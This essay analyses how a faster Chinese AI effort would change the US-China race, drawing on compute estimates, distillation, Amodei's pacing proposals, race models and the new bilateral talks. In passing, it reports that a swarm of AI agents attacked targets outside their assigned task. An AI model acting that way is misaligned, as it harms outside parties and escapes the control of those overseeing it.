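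In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. This can cheaply narrow the developer's lag, but it cannot take the developer past the model being copied. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that these efforts and the chip rules together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term, The Straits Times reports. In the same report, Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, sees hardly any effect on firms that build applications, because few of them train their own models.

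China is much better supplied with researchers than with chips. More than half of the studies at the leading AI conference had lead authors based in China, Yap notes. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to the AI Index. But American patents still receive more than half of the citations in later AI patents, a sign of their influence, according to CIW. Public money could keep more researchers in China and pay them better, but they would still need compute for their experiments.

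AI that speeds up its own development would probably favour the United States, which has better models and more chips to run them, at least at first. The formula treats u as constant, but in Tom Davidson's model AI takes over part of AI research. If this speed-up added 0.2 a year to American progress and nothing to China's, the most optimistic surge would close the gap in about eight years instead of 4.5.

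## How a faster Chinese effort would change the race

A Chinese surge could change the race well before China caught up, because American officials already care about small changes in the lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

### How much of the lead a surge could remove

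ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months. The crash programme of 560 billion yuan would add 60 percent to what large Chinese companies plan to spend in 2026. If it raised Chinese labs' compute by the same proportion, it would shorten the American lead by about two months. Halving the lead would require Chinese labs to have four times their current compute.

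The actual lag is only about seven months, because Chinese labs learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation alone recovers about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others, because followers also copy proven methods and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. A surge might therefore shorten the lag from seven months to five if drafting kept working as well as it does now. This rough calculation assumes that compute and capability keep their past relationship.

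### The room to slow down

The best-known argument about the purpose of the lead is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He called for slower progress because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets outside their assigned task that summer. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

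Researchers use each generation of models to study safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to work with each one.

Amodei wrote that pacing AI development would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slowed by more than that lead, he expected projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. The lead is already shorter than the year or two he wants, even if ChinaTalk is right to add two months for models that American labs keep to themselves. A faster Chinese effort would shorten it further. Amodei proposes widening the lead through tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

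ChinaTalk argues that China would probably slow down if American labs did. If American labs held back new models for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. If American labs gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months by the conversion above. The argument works best for a modest slowdown. If American labs stopped altogether, Chinese labs could learn from American models only until they reached the frontier. They would then advance as fast as their own compute allowed, and a crash programme would raise that speed.

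Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, questions whether Washington is waiting for a sufficient lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep saying that China is catching up. Qian attributes this partly to fear and to a habit of mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements.

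Qian finds that neither China's engineers nor its electricity is decisive, though people who expect China to win often cite both. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips.

Qian is right that a condition without a number can never be met, so anyone who wants to wait for a larger lead should have to say how many months would be enough. But this does not refute Amodei's narrower point. If a surge cut the measured lead from seven months to five, American companies would have less time to spare, even if everyone in Washington stayed calm.

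Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues against relying on the American lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead, so an agreement with China will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research soon, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. If he is right, a Chinese surge of two months hardly affects the safety case, but it could make Beijing more reluctant to negotiate.

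Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected calls for a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He has a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate, since his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking would benefit the leader, though that does not make his argument wrong. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

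### What the race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how a shrinking lead affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures hostility, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

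Suppose two teams know each other's capability, e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by going below 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × (1 − e), or 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.3, which beats the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader therefore cannot go above 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

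| Lead | Hostility (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 percent |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |

In this example, halving the lead triples the risk, and halving the hostility as well returns it to its original level. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, adds that teams sacrifice a smaller part of their score for safety when capabilities vary more widely. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the real probability of a disaster.

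*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. In the model, the follower also chooses less safety than the leader, but this does no harm because only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A real follower could cause one with a system that is months behind the best.

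In the model, each team also chooses only once, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed continuously and can react to each other. If the danger is low and the firms discount the future in a particular way, both always race. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing can each be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the danger is high, only pacing is stable out of the two.

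The two theories differ on whether transparency makes a race safer. In their one-shot model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind knows how much safety to cut. In the repeated game, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The repeated game seems closer to a rivalry that lasts for years, in which each side has time to notice that the other has sped up. That makes outside evaluators more useful than the one-shot model suggests.

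*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared competition and patenting among British listed firms. In its theory, firms that are level invest heavily because a small lead lets them escape a price war. A firm far behind gains little from catching up, because it would then face close rivals, so stiffer competition can make it give up. By this reasoning, a Chinese surge that narrowed the gap should make American firms invest more, while a gap that kept widening might discourage Chinese firms.

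Chinese companies are still competing, and their AI capex was on course to double in 2026. One reason is that building on the leaders' work makes it cheap to follow them. Another is that governments do not need a return, as Beijing showed by repeatedly enlarging its chip fund.

The race models also assume one prize and one winner, but several companies already sell powerful AI at the same time. They hold capability fixed, although public money would change it, and they leave out the follower's ability to learn from the leader. Most importantly, applying them to the United States and China means treating each country as one team. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and the gap between them is probably smaller than the gap between either of them and any Chinese lab. American firms could therefore cut back on safety to beat each other even if China did not increase its spending.

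### How Washington might answer

The United States would probably respond to a Chinese surge with export controls, public money or looser rules. These responses differ greatly in cost and effect.

Spending more would be the most expensive US response. The Chinese crash programme would cost about $83 billion a year. To keep the same ratio of US to Chinese spending, the United States would have to raise its own spending of roughly $800 billion a year by 60 percent, or $480 billion. A US programme with the same share of economic output as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost $122 billion, an increase of only 15 percent. By the conversion above, 15 percent more compute would add less than three weeks to the US lead, although putting all the chips in one project could add more.

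Export controls cost the Treasury very little. If Chinese companies spent 60 percent more but controls raised the price of compute by 60 percent, they would get no more compute than before. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three export control bills: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Controls on chips would do less if the extra money went to building chip factories in China, so the MATCH Act's limits on servicing chipmaking equipment could matter more over several years. Export controls would also strengthen Beijing's original reason for spending.

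Loosening AI rules is politically the easiest American response to a faster Chinese effort. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* collects examples of American politicians who already cite China as a reason to do so. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China without "European style regulations".

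Companies have encouraged this argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the AI war, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In 1983, DARPA's director won funding from Congress by citing a Japanese threat that he did not believe in. The announcement of a Chinese programme might therefore loosen American rules before the programme had bought any chips.

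Yet looser rules would win back little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares the cost of safety rules with an American compute advantage of about ten to one and finds their effect on the race so small that even its direction is uncertain. This seems right for the light rules Washington has considered, but it would not hold for a year-long pause. Race rhetoric has not blocked every safety measure either. In September 2026, the White House signed an accord with AI companies that called for steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators.

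### What a state takeover could cost Chinese labs

If Beijing wanted faster results than subsidies could deliver, it could take control of the leading labs and pool their chips. This would help most with very large training runs, which no Chinese company can easily afford alone. A well-funded state programme could also merge small teams and raise salaries. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

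State control would reduce some of these gains. Researchers abroad would be less likely to return to a laboratory they could not freely leave. Officials might also back the wrong companies, as they often did when they drew up the list of approved shipyards. A state laboratory would probably have to use Huawei's chips even for work that Nvidia's do better.

Secrecy would also slow Chinese labs by reducing what they learn from each other. They now publish methods and release models, so an advance at DeepSeek soon helps Alibaba and others. A state programme that classified its work would end much of this exchange. It would also give American companies a stronger reason to stop Chinese users from distilling their models. If drafting is worth at least 6.5 months, losing a third of it would cancel the two months gained from extra compute. The state's intelligence services might make up for this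 by stealing more, so the net effect could go either way. No country has yet taken over a leading AI lab, so the closest evidence comes from industries where technology changes more slowly.

A secret programme would also make Qian's measure unreliable. Researchers know how far behind China is because Chinese labs release their models promptly. If the state withheld new models, the published lag would grow while the true one might shrink. American officials would have to guess at China's progress and would probably overestimate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

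### Cheap models without a lead

Public money could also help Chinese companies spread models that are not the best. Their open-weight models earn little, and subsidised compute would let the companies keep giving them away longer than private investors might tolerate.

An opinion piece in The Daily Wire calls this the real Chinese threat, since most businesses would choose a model with 80 percent of the capability at 20 percent of the cost. Those percentages are illustrative, but China's large share of model downloads and token traffic suggests the argument has some force. But popularity does not fund the next model. China would still gain influence over standards and software, and perhaps customers for its cloud services and robots.

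Free Chinese models would affect safety even if China stayed behind. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, and 80,000 Hours expects an equally capable Chinese model within months. If a Chinese lab published one, banks and hospitals would have only that lag in which to repair their software. A surge that shortened the lag from seven months to five would give them over a quarter less time.

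### What Beijing is trying to win

The effects of a surge depend on whether Beijing wants to build general AI first or use existing AI widely. The evidence for the second aim is stronger and includes the AI Plus policy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts being a year or two behind in models while it builds up its own chip industry and puts weaker AI into robots, drones and weapons. It says Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, or they would worry more about being behind. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, by a writer who worked on the White House's AI plan, also says the two countries understand the competition differently. American companies have bet much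 of the economy on advanced AI being near and depending mainly on compute.

There is also evidence that Beijing is interested in general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The very large computing clusters in the 15th Five-Year Plan and the state companies' investment in DeepSeek also fit this aim. Beijing may also be keeping its options open, since both aims first require more chips.

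Spending on chips therefore cannot show whether China is racing to build general AI or aiming to apply AI widely. An order to pool computing power for one training run, or a ban on releasing the best models openly, would be a better sign of a race to general AI. Neither had happened by December 2026. If China's aim is to apply AI, a surge in funding would threaten Amodei's lead less, and speed up the spread of Chinese AI more, than if it were racing to general AI. That aim could change, particularly if American AI produced a military advantage that Chinese leaders could not ignore.

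### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that they wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, which is little evidence that Beijing shares the goal of superintelligence.

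Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A surge in China's effort that strengthened this belief would make a broader agreement harder.

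*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent on 11 November as saying that the dialogue had begun. The two governments were still establishing the incident channel, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Eight days later, the American rule on rented computing power took effect, and China's Commerce Ministry objected. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had suggested in May that holding separate meetings on chips would improve the atmosphere.

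Nothing in the dialogue limits how fast either country develops AI, and such a limit would be hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the nuclear test ban of 1963 covered only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. A data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The newspaper also describes a race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints. This ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its chip supply falls. Reports of real accidents, passed through the new channel, could change how much damage Beijing expects from a catastrophe.
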